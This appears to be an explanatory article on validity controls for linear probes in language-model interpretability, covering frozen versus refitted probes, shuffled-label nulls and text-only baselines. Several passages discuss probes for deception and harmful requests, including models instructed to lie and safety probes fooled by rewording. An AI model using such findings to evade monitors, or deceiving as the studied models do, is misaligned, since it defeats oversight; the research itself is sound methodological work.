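# Validity controls for probe-based interpretability findings: refitting probes on tested activations

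## What is a readout probe, and what can go wrong with a finding that rests on one?

A readout probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes probes on image classifiers and compares them to thermometers placed at many points inside the network, because they measure it without changing it. Researchers now use probes on language models to look for properties that are not stated in the model's output, such as whether a statement is true, whether an answer is deceptive or whether a request is harmful. A few hundred labelled examples are often enough to train a probe. Interpreting its score is much harder, and most problems arise when the score changes from one setting to another.

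### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running total, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, it is 4,096.

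Activations are the vectors that a network computes at a given layer and token position. For most language-model probes that means the residual stream after one chosen layer, often at the last token of the prompt, where the model has the whole prompt behind it and is about to answer. Call one such vector h. A linear probe turns it into a single score:

s = w · h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant offset. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the results and adds b to get the score. If the score is above a threshold, usually zero, the probe outputs "yes". With h = (2, 1), w = (1, −0.5) and b = −1, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the output is "yes". Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that activations can move in any direction at right angles to w without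 changing the score.

Fitting a probe means choosing w and b so that its scores match the labels on a set of training examples. Good performance on those examples is almost no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, because a linear classifier with more weights than examples can nearly always separate the training set, whatever the labels. Tsatsos, for example, had 450 labelled prompts and up to 5,120 weights. Researchers therefore evaluate the probe only on held-out data, which are examples they did not use to fit it.

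The 450 prompts came from XSTest, a test set in which harmless requests share alarming words with harmful ones ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Tsatsos held out whole groups of similarly worded prompts for testing. This was a harder test than a random split because a probe could not benefit from having trained on the same kind of wording.

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. It depends on the mix of classes. If nine prompts in ten are safe, a probe that labels every prompt "safe" is 90% accurate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUC), does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

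A probe can still tend to rank toxic prompts above harmless ones on a new dataset even when a threshold set on older data misses most of the toxic ones. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, then applied it to OR-Bench, a set of prompts from a different source. It caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts there, although the same probes ranked toxic prompts above harmless ones with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84. The threshold missed so many because toxic prompts in OR-Bench got lower scores than unsafe prompts in XSTest.

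A probe that has picked up nothing useful has an AUROC of about 0.5, not 0. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranks every negative example above every positive one, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly. Reversing the sign of the score changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a truth probe with an average AUROC of 0.006 on models that had learned to answer falsely; with the sign reversed, the average would be 0.994.

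### One probe, two prompts

A condition is a setting in which a researcher collects activations: a prompt, a checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training), or an intervention on the network while it runs. A frozen probe is one that a researcher fits in one condition and applies unchanged in another.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model still represents the truth of statements when it is instructed to lie. She gives it true and false statements under a prompt to answer honestly, fits a probe to tell the two apart, and gets an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out statements. When she reruns the held-out statements under a prompt to play a liar, the frozen probe's AUROC is 0.55. (The numbers are invented.) This drop could have at least four causes, so it doesn't establish that the instruction to lie wiped out the model's representation of truth.

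She could be right that the information is gone, in the sense that it is absent from the layer and token where she measured. Under the liar prompt, the model may never compute whether the statement is true, or it may compute this and not carry the result there. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do delete information.

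The information may also still be present in a different encoding. A property need not keep the same direction in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A probe fitted before the rotation would then fail even though the model had lost no information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A probe frozen on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting removed about half of the apparent loss, although the paper warns that the gap between the two probes does not cleanly separate re-encoding from lost information.

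The probe may instead have been reading something else all along, which correlated with truth under the honest prompt but not under the other. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Decodability* that many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may really be reading which word it is. Jayabahu built a game in which the model learns a secret bit and should report it to an ally and its opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are the same on every trial, so a probe fitted on those trials could be reading either. With a rival they are opposites, which is why the AUROC was 0.006. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, though they also had about twice as many training examples.

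Something similar happens outside toy games. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sources, but accuracy fell as low as zero on malicious prompts from other collections. That figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy on a test set containing only malicious prompts measures how many scores clear the threshold, and a general drop in scores could produce a zero. A later experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the harmful content with something harmless and kept the sentence frame, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these correctly. When the researchers reworded the harmless questions on two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83%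 and 100%. The probes had relied heavily on how people phrase malicious requests.

Finally, the new sample may be too small or too noisy. With 20 true and 20 false statements, an uninformative probe will score between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of samples. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would still be too large to attribute to chance, but the researcher could not tell whether the true value is 0.5 or 0.65, or, therefore, whether the probe still carries any information. With 500 of each, this range shrinks to roughly 0.46 to 0.54, and a score of 0.55 would mean that the probe still ranks the statements slightly better than chance.

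These explanations can overlap, because two conditions rarely differ in only one way. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen probes on networks with random weights reached 20.6% to 28.9% accuracy on fresh text with numbered sentences, and 11.1% to 12.2% on the same text without the numbers. But removing the numbers also shortened the text and changed the token positions. The paper concludes only that information may still be recoverable when a probe fails to transfer. One way to check is to fit a new probe on the activations being tested.

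### What a high score can mean

The 0.95 score deserves as much suspicion as the 0.55. It could mean that the model computed whether each statement was true, as the researcher hopes, but it could also come from the wording of the input or from the probe's own training.

Training a classifier on the text alone shows how well the wording predicts the label. On XSTest, the best of Tsatsos's text-only classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.728, well below the 0.878 to 0.931 reached by probes on the activations of four models. On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so the margin for the weakest model was only 0.029. Wang and colleagues found that simple word-count classifiers mostly exceeded 95% accuracy on malicious requests when tested on the same sources they were trained on.

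A probe may be reading a copy of the answer that the model has carried forward from the prompt. This is possible in Jayabahu's main game, where the prompt states the secret bit. A variant makes the model infer the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes could read the stated bit by layer 4, but for the inferred bit they stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. This is decent evidence that the model computes something along the way.

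Even an untrained network can make a property easier for a probe to read. Alain and Bengio put probes into a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The network had learned nothing about digits, but its random layers happened to put information already in the pixels into a form the probes could use more easily.

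The probe can also learn the task from its labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict the tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe predicted 71.2% of the random tags correctly, compared with 97.2% of real part-of-speech tags. The model could not have encoded the random tags, so the probe must have memorised which tag went with each word. Testing on held-out sentences did not reveal this because the same words appear in them. A larger, nonlinear probe scored 92.8% on random tags and 97.3% on real ones, so very little of its score can be credited to the model. This is a major reason for keeping probes linear.

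### How much a finding claims

Papers that rest on probes make claims of quite different strength, and the wording does not always show which one is meant. The most modest claim is that a property is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe predicts it on held-out activations better than a stated baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, imagines an experiment with a result of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The question cannot be answered without a baseline, and the number depends on the choice of probe and dataset as well as on the model.

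A frozen probe is the right way to test the stronger claim that the model encodes the property in the same way across conditions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), for instance, trains a probe to identify one of five hidden concepts under one combination of fine-tuning and prompting, then tests it under every other combination, where chance accuracy is 20%. High accuracy under the other combinations supports a shared encoding, though not necessarily an identical one. Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35° between four base models and their fine-tuned successors, yet the frozen probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027.

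The strongest claim is that the model uses the information to produce its output. A probe score cannot establish this, as Belinkov stresses, because researchers train the probe separately from the model and nothing in the model depends on it. To test the claim, they have to intervene on the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the invented example, the score of 0.95 is evidence that the information can be decoded under the honest prompt, if the text-only baseline is well below it. The score of 0.55 is evidence against a shared encoding.

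To decide between explanations, researchers add controls. A negative control is a test that should show no effect if the claimed explanation is right. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are an example. If a probe's score comes from grammar in the activations, the score should fall sharply when the tags are random. A positive control is a test with a known effect, used to confirm that the method can detect one. Before the researcher interprets her 0.55, she could check that a probe on the liar-prompt activations recovers something that must be there, such as whether the statement is about a city or an animal.

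## What does refitting the probe on the tested activations show?

To refit a probe, a researcher trains a new one on part of the tested condition's activations and scores it on the rest. In the invented example, the frozen probe's AUROC fell from 0.95 under the honest prompt to 0.55 under the liar prompt. If a refitted probe reaches 0.93 under the liar prompt, the truth of the statements is still linearly decodable there, so the instruction to lie didn't remove it. If the refitted probe also scores 0.55, the result is consistent with the researcher's claim, but also with several more mundane explanations.

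### The procedure

The researcher splits the statements into two parts, trains a new probe on one part, and scores both the frozen and the refitted probe on the other part. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) used 70% of the examples for training and 30% for testing, removed exact duplicates, and kept examples built from the same template on the same side of the split.

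If the same statements appear under both prompts, the test statements must be kept out of both probes' training data. Otherwise the frozen probe may have learned the labels of some test statements under the honest prompt, which gives it an unfair advantage over the refitted probe.

The frozen and refitted probes also need to be tested on the same trials. Jayabahu took probes fitted on a game in which the prompt states the secret bit and applied them to a version in which the model has to infer it. These frozen probes scored as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the second version reached 1.000 by layer 24. But Jayabahu scored the frozen probes on every collected trial and the refitted ones only on held-out trials. A gap of 0.7 is much too large to be explained by this difference in test trials, but a gap of 0.03 might be.

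The refitted probe should otherwise match the original in layer, token position, probe type, number of training examples and regularisation (a penalty on large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting noise). If it gets more data or a better-tuned penalty, it may score higher for that reason alone.

Keeping these things fixed is harder than it sounds. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that the last entry in the standard list of hidden states for the Pythia models comes after an extra normalisation step, while the others do not. Token positions are also hard to match across model families. Jayabahu notes that the third token from the end can be a different kind of token in Llama and in Gemma, because the two wrap their prompts differently.

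*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* tried three regularisation strengths, training on 270 trials and checking on the other 90, then trained the probe on all 360 with the best strength before freezing it. A fair refit would repeat that search within its own training examples. The paper also reran the original inputs through the networks. Purely numerical differences between the new activations and the stored ones changed the frozen probes' accuracy by up to 2.22 percentage points, so a difference of a point or two between separate runs means little.

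### Why the test examples must be new

A probe with more weights than training examples can fit almost any labels, so refitting would nearly always succeed if a researcher scored the probe on those same examples, even if the activations contained no information about the truth.

Neuroscientists call this kind of circularity "double dipping" and argued about it for a long time. In 2009, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that it can occur even when the training and test sets look separate. They used brain scans of people who judged whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. They selected the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) whose activity differed between conditions, and only then split the data into training and test halves. A classifier could tell which judgement people were making, and which category of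 object they saw, with more than 90% accuracy.

The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. The researchers had used all the data to pick the voxels, so the test half had already influenced the choice. After they corrected this, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, they could no longer decode the judgement, but they could still decode the object category, with a lower accuracy of about 75%. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis with this error, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think that all of those papers' main claims were wrong.

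With probes, researchers usually make this mistake when choosing the layer. A researcher who refits at 32 layers and reports the one with the highest test score has used the test set to choose the layer. This favours the refitted probe if the frozen probe's layer was fixed in advance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* leaves out an older set of results for this reason. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the original layer or choosing one on a third set of examples.

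### Five cases worked by hand

A network with two activations shows what the two scores can distinguish. Let the property y be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with equal numbers of each. In the reference condition, the activations are h = (y, 0) plus a little random noise in both coordinates. The frozen probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so its score is the first coordinate, and it classifies every statement correctly.

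| Tested activations | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: (y, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift: (y + 3, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Move: (0, y) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flip: (−y, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss: (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the shift, true statements score about 4 and false ones about 2. Both scores are above zero, so the frozen probe classifies every statement as true and is right half the time. It still scores every true statement above every false one, but a paper that reported only accuracy would make the probe look like a complete failure.

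After the move, the first coordinate contains only noise, so the frozen probe ranks statements at random. A refitted probe learns w = (0, 1) and recovers y. After the flip, false statements score +1 and true ones −1, so the frozen probe gets every answer wrong, and a refitted probe learns the opposite sign. When y is lost, both coordinates contain only noise and neither probe can do better than chance.

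The frozen AUROC is 0.5 for both the move and the loss. Only the refit tells them apart.

### Reading the two scores together

Real scores are less clear-cut, but the main combinations are the same. In the table below, "high" means clearly better than a stated baseline, and "low" means no better than that baseline.

| Frozen | Refitted | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
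| High | High | The property is linearly decodable, and the old direction still works | Whether the encoding changed in ways the old probe cannot register |
| Low | High | The property is linearly decodable, but the old probe no longer fits | Whether the encoding changed, or the old probe was reading something else all along |
| Low | Low | Neither probe could decode the property at this layer and token | Whether it is absent, encoded nonlinearly, located elsewhere, or too hard to learn from this many examples |
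| High | Low | The property is linearly decodable, and the refit went wrong | Why the refit went wrong |

If the old probe's AUROC is far below 0.5, the probe fails as it stands but would work with its sign reversed, so the result doesn't fit neatly into "high" or "low".

Neuroscientists have used the frozen test since before language models existed, training a classifier on brain activity from one situation and testing it on another. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviews the method. In one of its examples, from 2008, volunteers either made the hand shapes from rock, paper, scissors or watched someone else make them. In a region towards the back of the brain, classifiers could tell the three shapes apart within each task, but a classifier trained on one task and tested on the other did no better than chance. This pattern of low frozen accuracy and high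 refitted accuracy suggests that the region encodes performed and observed actions differently, perhaps in separate but intermingled groups of neurons.

A later team selected voxels differently and did find transfer in that region, so the original failure may have come from a weak measurement. In another experiment by this team, a classifier trained on imagined actions worked on performed ones, but not the other way round. That can happen when one condition has an extra cue that the classifier learns to rely on, so it is worth running the frozen test in both directions and reporting both scores. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* averages the two, which would hide an asymmetry like this one.

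Two high scores do not prove that the encoding stayed the same. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, studied the primary visual cortex, where earlier work had established that the code for a pattern's position depends on the pattern's orientation. They trained classifiers to read position at one orientation, and the classifiers still worked at others. Taken alone, this result would have wrongly suggested that the code does not depend on orientation. This can happen because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so different neurons can produce the same reading.

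A probe on a language model takes individual activations as input, so it avoids that problem, but it still can't detect any change orthogonal to its direction.

Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend testing whether the frozen classifier beats chance in the new condition and whether it does worse there than in the old one. If it beats chance and shows no drop, a shared code is likely. If it drops and no longer beats chance, the code probably depends on the condition. If it clearly drops but still beats chance, they call the result inconclusive. Many probe results fall into this last category, including the drop from 0.864 to 0.714 during training on a coding reward.

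It is odd for the frozen probe to score high and the refitted probe to score low. The frozen probe is itself linear, so if it predicts the property on held-out examples, the property is linearly decodable regardless of how the refitted probe scores. The refit was probably poor, most often because it used too few examples.

Giving the toy network 4,096 activations instead of two shows how easily this happens. The first activation is y, the others are 0, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 added to it. The frozen probe, which reads only the first activation, has an AUROC of 0.92. The refitted probe's weights are the difference between the average activations of the true and false examples, a sensible method for this kind of noise. Its AUROC is about 0.56 with 40 training examples, 0.66 with 400, and still only 0.84 with 4,000. Each of the 4,095 useless activations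 gets a small weight by chance, and together these weights add enough noise to lower the AUROC. Refitting is easier on real activations, and regularisation helps, but the problem is the same.

A refit can also fail because its training examples cover too narrow a range. One of Jayabahu's refits failed on trials with a rival because its training examples included only trials with an ally.

### A refitted score is a lower bound

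The refitted probe's score is a lower bound, within sampling error on the test set, on what a researcher could decode from these activations, because another probe might do better. Fitting on more examples or choosing a better penalty could also raise the score. With the 4,096 noisy activations above, a refit on 40 examples would have suggested that almost nothing could be decoded.

A refitted linear probe can also miss information that is still in the activations. Suppose the activations are (u, u × y), where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and u is +1 or −1 at random. True statements give (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and false ones give (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each pair occupies opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair from the other. Every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, as it would if the activations contained no information about y. But multiplying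 the two activations gives y exactly.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that is present and information that a linear probe can decode. A more flexible probe may better estimate what is present, but it can also more easily learn the task from its labels, as the random-tag experiments showed. The survey also describes work that measures how much training data a probe needs to perform well, which can reveal a difference that the final score doesn't show. If a probe needs 50 examples under the honest prompt but 5,000 under the liar prompt, truth has become harder to extract, even if both probes end up at 0.95.

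A low refitted score is most informative when the same procedure has succeeded in a comparable case, such as on the same property in the reference condition with the same number of examples. A high refitted score needs a different check, because the new probe may have fitted the labels or the wording of the prompts. Refitting with shuffled labels tests the first possibility.

### What the gap does not measure

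Subtracting the frozen score from the refitted one does not give the amount by which the encoding changed, even in the toy example.

Rotating the original activations by an angle θ gives (y cos θ, y sin θ), of which the frozen probe reads y cos θ. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the frozen probe's AUROC is still 0.99 at 80°, but it falls to 0.5 at 90° and 0.01 at 100°. The refitted probe's AUROC is 1 at every angle. The gap between the two probes therefore stays close to zero up to about 80°, then rises to nearly 1 by 100°.

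The gap also depends on the noise. After a 60° rotation, the gap is zero if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With the same rotation and a standard deviation of 1, the frozen probe scores 0.76 and the best possible refit scores 0.92, a gap of 0.16.

*RST* (2026), a paper on variational autoencoders (networks that compress data into a short code and reconstruct it), proves that after any rotation of the code, a readout rotated in the same way decodes it exactly as well as before. For a linear probe with weights w, an activation h and a rotation Q, (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h, so every score is unchanged. A perfect refit is therefore compatible with any rotation of the activations, large or small, or with none.

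In practice, several factors also affect the gap between the refitted and frozen scores. If a property's direction has changed and its signal has weakened, both changes lower the frozen score, but only the weaker signal lowers the refitted score. An undertrained refit makes the gap too small or even negative, while a new probe that exploits wording found only in the tested condition makes it too large. Reporting both scores is therefore more informative than reporting only their difference.

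### Refitting a little at a time

A full refit changes every weight in the probe. Smaller repairs can narrow down what went wrong, because each corrects for only certain kinds of change.

The smallest change is to move the threshold. In the shift example, changing b from 0 to −3 restores perfect accuracy. Moving the threshold doesn't change the probe's direction or the order of its scores, so if it restores accuracy, the old probe was still ranking examples correctly. In Duan's setting, it would have helped only if the probes had lost accuracy but kept their AUROC.

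The next repair is an alignment map, a matrix that converts each new activation vector into something close to its old counterpart. The researcher fits the matrix using activations from the same inputs in both conditions, then applies the frozen probe to the converted activations. If the activations moved from (y, 0) to (0, y), a matrix that swaps the two coordinates lets the frozen probe read y again. If the sign of y flipped, the matrix has to reverse the sign of the first coordinate. No matrix can recover y if the new activations no longer contain it.

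Fitting the map requires no labels, only pairs of activations from matching inputs, so the map cannot have memorised the labels. Applying the map and then the probe is equivalent to applying a single linear probe, because w · (Ah) equals (Aᵀw) · h, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. If this aligned probe works on held-out examples, the property is linearly decodable in the new condition. But if the original probe was detecting something other than truth, the aligned probe probably is too.

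For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, A has nearly 17 million entries, so it could easily overfit. Duan used separate prompts to fit the map and made one map for each combination of model, update and layer. Duan used the same map for probes of four different properties, so it couldn't be tailored to any one of them. Duan also tried random rotations, and maps fitted after shuffling the pairs so that each activation was matched with the wrong input. Both made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on the real correspondence between old and new activations.

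Duan ordered the repairs from least to most demanding: do nothing, align, recalibrate the scores, train on a few labels, and retrain in full. Duan then looked for the least demanding repair that recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. Out of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair and alignment was enough for the other 111. This is good evidence that the property survived in those cases but, as Duan acknowledges, little evidence about the more demanding repairs, because none of them was ever needed. Recalibration was very unlikely to help anyway, because it cannot change AUROC, Duan's measure of success, unless it reverses the order of the scores.

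If alignment fails and a full refit succeeds, the property is still in the activations, but the map did not restore it to a form the old probe could detect. The property's representation may have changed differently from the rest of the activations. The map may also have fitted it poorly, since a matrix fitted to reproduce thousands of activations can do well overall and still miss a property that accounts for very little of their variation.

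## How can you tell whether a refitted probe reads the activations or merely fits the labels?

A refit lets the probe start again with whatever labels the researcher supplies, and a linear probe on a language model has room to fit almost any of them. Thomas Cover worked out how much room in 1965. Take N points with d coordinates each, in no special arrangement, and label each one "true" or "false". There are 2^N ways to do this, and a linear classifier with an offset can separate this many of them:

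2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For three points in a plane, the formula gives 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points, it gives 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. The classifier can separate every labelling when N is at most d + 1, and half of them when N is 2(d + 1). In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, it can therefore separate half of all possible labellings of 8,194 examples.

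Most researchers fit their probes on far fewer examples than that, so only held-out scores count as evidence. Even a held-out score is meaningful only when compared with the null distribution, which is the scores the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find.

### Shuffled labels

The simplest way to get a null distribution is to shuffle the labels, fit a new probe, score it on held-out examples whose labels are also shuffled, and repeat this a few hundred times. The p-value is then

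p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, just under 0.005.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used this null while studying whether language models can report that a researcher has altered their activations. The models could not do so. In the two with the most trials, the answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The alteration might have left no trace to report, so Ferrara trained a linear probe to detect it. Ferrara ran each of 96 questions through the model once with the alteration and once without, which gave 144 activation vectors for training and 48 for testing. The probe was 95.8% accurate on Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% on Mistral-7B. Because both classes contain the same questions, wording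 alone cannot explain either result.

After shuffling, accuracy averaged close to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, as 48 coin tosses would give. The 95th percentile was 62.5%, and none of the 200 shuffles for either model reached the real accuracy. The Mistral result is weaker than the Qwen result, at 3.3 standard deviations above chance compared with 6.3, but it is still hard to attribute to luck.

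Ferrara's software had a different rule for passing this test, and both probes failed it. The rule required every shuffled score to fall within 10 points of chance. The largest deviations were 12.5 and 10.4 points after five shuffles, and 22.9 and 20.8 after 200. Ferrara admits that the rule was wrong. The largest deviation keeps growing as the researcher adds shuffles, so estimating the null more accurately made the test harder to pass. The rule should instead have checked whether the real score exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled scores. Ferrara left the failed flag in the released files and explained it in the paper, which is more useful to readers than correcting the threshold without telling them.

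For each shuffle of the labels, the researcher has to repeat everything she did with the real labels, including choosing the penalty and the layer. Suppose she refits at 32 layers, tests on 75 true and 75 false statements, and reports the best layer. If the layers gave independent scores, the best AUROC would average about 0.60 even if no layer carried any information about the labels. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the actual average will be lower, but she can't know how much lower unless she also picks the best layer in each shuffle.

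Refitting the probe after each shuffle also matters. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, compared two nulls on synthetic activations with no real effect, where a test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. One null resampled the test items but kept the fitted probe, so it missed the variation from fitting. Its false alarm rate ranged from 3.0% to 8.7%. The other shuffled the labels and refitted the probe, which gave a rate of 2.0% to 2.5%.

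Refitting a probe hundreds of times can take little compute. Braun uses ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes squared weights. Its predictions are the labels multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the activations, so a researcher can compute the matrix once and get the held-out predictions for each new shuffle of the labels with a single multiplication.

### Random labels that a probe can learn

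Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the inputs, so memorising the training examples doesn't help a probe on the test set. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are a tougher control, because each word keeps the same tag in every sentence, so memorised tags also help on new sentences. The best possible accuracy on this control is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus whatever the probe gets right by chance on the others.

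Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on random ones. For part-of-speech tags, selectivity was 26.0 points with their linear probe and only 4.5 with the larger, nonlinear one. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real labels, which would look excellent without the control, but it scored 93.0% on random labels, for a selectivity of −0.7.

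Cutting the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 somewhat limited its ability to fit random tags. Its accuracy on them fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its accuracy on real tags barely changed. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to limit what a probe could fit, but it made no useful difference.

A refitted probe can therefore pass the shuffling test and still get much of its score from memorised items. In the liar-prompt example, the statements might be about cities, with several per city. If most statements about one city are true, a refitted probe can learn that and use it on the test set. The researcher could measure this effect by giving each city one random label and refitting, or prevent it by keeping all statements about a city together in either the training set or the test set.

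In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) applied the same idea to token positions. They took activation vectors from a model's written-out reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. The label was whether the model then answered correctly. Across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted this label on unseen questions with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

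However, vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels only among vectors at the same position. This preserved each position's success rate but randomized which questions succeeded. Probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, leaving mean selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263, so position explains little of the original result.

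They also gave each position a fixed random label, the closest equivalent to the random tags. Control probes scored 0.615 and 0.599 on these labels, so the activations encode position well enough for a probe to use it to memorise some of them.

Selectivity under the within-position shuffle was positive for all 50 probes, but this offers limited reassurance. The weakest, Qwen's probe for the Causal Judgement task, had an AUROC of 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across the five test folds. Its selectivity was 0.042, so the control must have scored 0.482. Over two-fifths of the probe's apparent advantage therefore comes from the control falling below chance. Against the fixed random labels, the same probe's selectivity was −0.021.

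The within-position shuffle mixes labels from different questions, so it can't rule out the possibility that the probe recognises the kinds of question on which most insertions succeed. That would raise the probe's real score but not its control score. Shuffling labels within each question would preserve each question's success rate and show how much of the score comes from recognising kinds of question.

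### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Selectivity is based on the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe itself. If so, a probe should learn random tags about equally well from any activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a copy with random weights. They used a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and a prompting method, which trains a set of vectors to put before the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

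| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |

Accuracy on random tags fell sharply with all three methods. This makes sense because the probe must identify a word before it can look up the word's memorised tag, and training evidently made words easier to identify. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe is too flexible or that word identity is very easy to read from the activations.

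The best method depends on which control is used. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, at 19.80 points, but on the untrained copy it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58% accuracy), so it seems to learn the least by itself.

This weakens any comparison of selectivity between conditions. If selectivity drops after a prompt change, the property may have become harder to decode, or the words may have become easier to identify. Hewitt and Liang faced a similar problem when comparing two layers of ELMo. The second layer had slightly lower accuracy on real tags (96.6% compared with 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 compared with 26.0), and they suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. Reporting accuracy on both the real and control tasks, rather than only the difference, shows which one changed.

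The untrained network is also a useful control for the real task, because it shows how well a probe can do with only the architecture and the input words. Random layers, for example, made handwritten digits easier to classify. On untrained GPT-2, the linear probe got 38.84% of real tags right, three times the rate of guessing the most common tag, and nothing GPT-2 learned can account for that. Training GPT-2 raised the probe's accuracy to 89.56%, but this doesn't establish that the trained model works out parts of speech. The probe would also improve if the model merely preserved each word and its neighbours more clearly.

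### How much the text gives away

None of these controls reliably catches a probe that reads the label from the wording. Real labels can follow from the wording while shuffled ones do not, and a trained model may preserve wording better than an untrained one. This is the job of a text-only classifier, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses such classifiers to put probe scores on a common scale. The scale is built on R², the share of a quantity's variation that a predictor explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The floor is the best R² possible from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible from the full input. The normalised score is

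U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, a probe with an R² of 0.75 has recovered half of the available gain. If the floor were 0.75, the same probe would have a U of 0.

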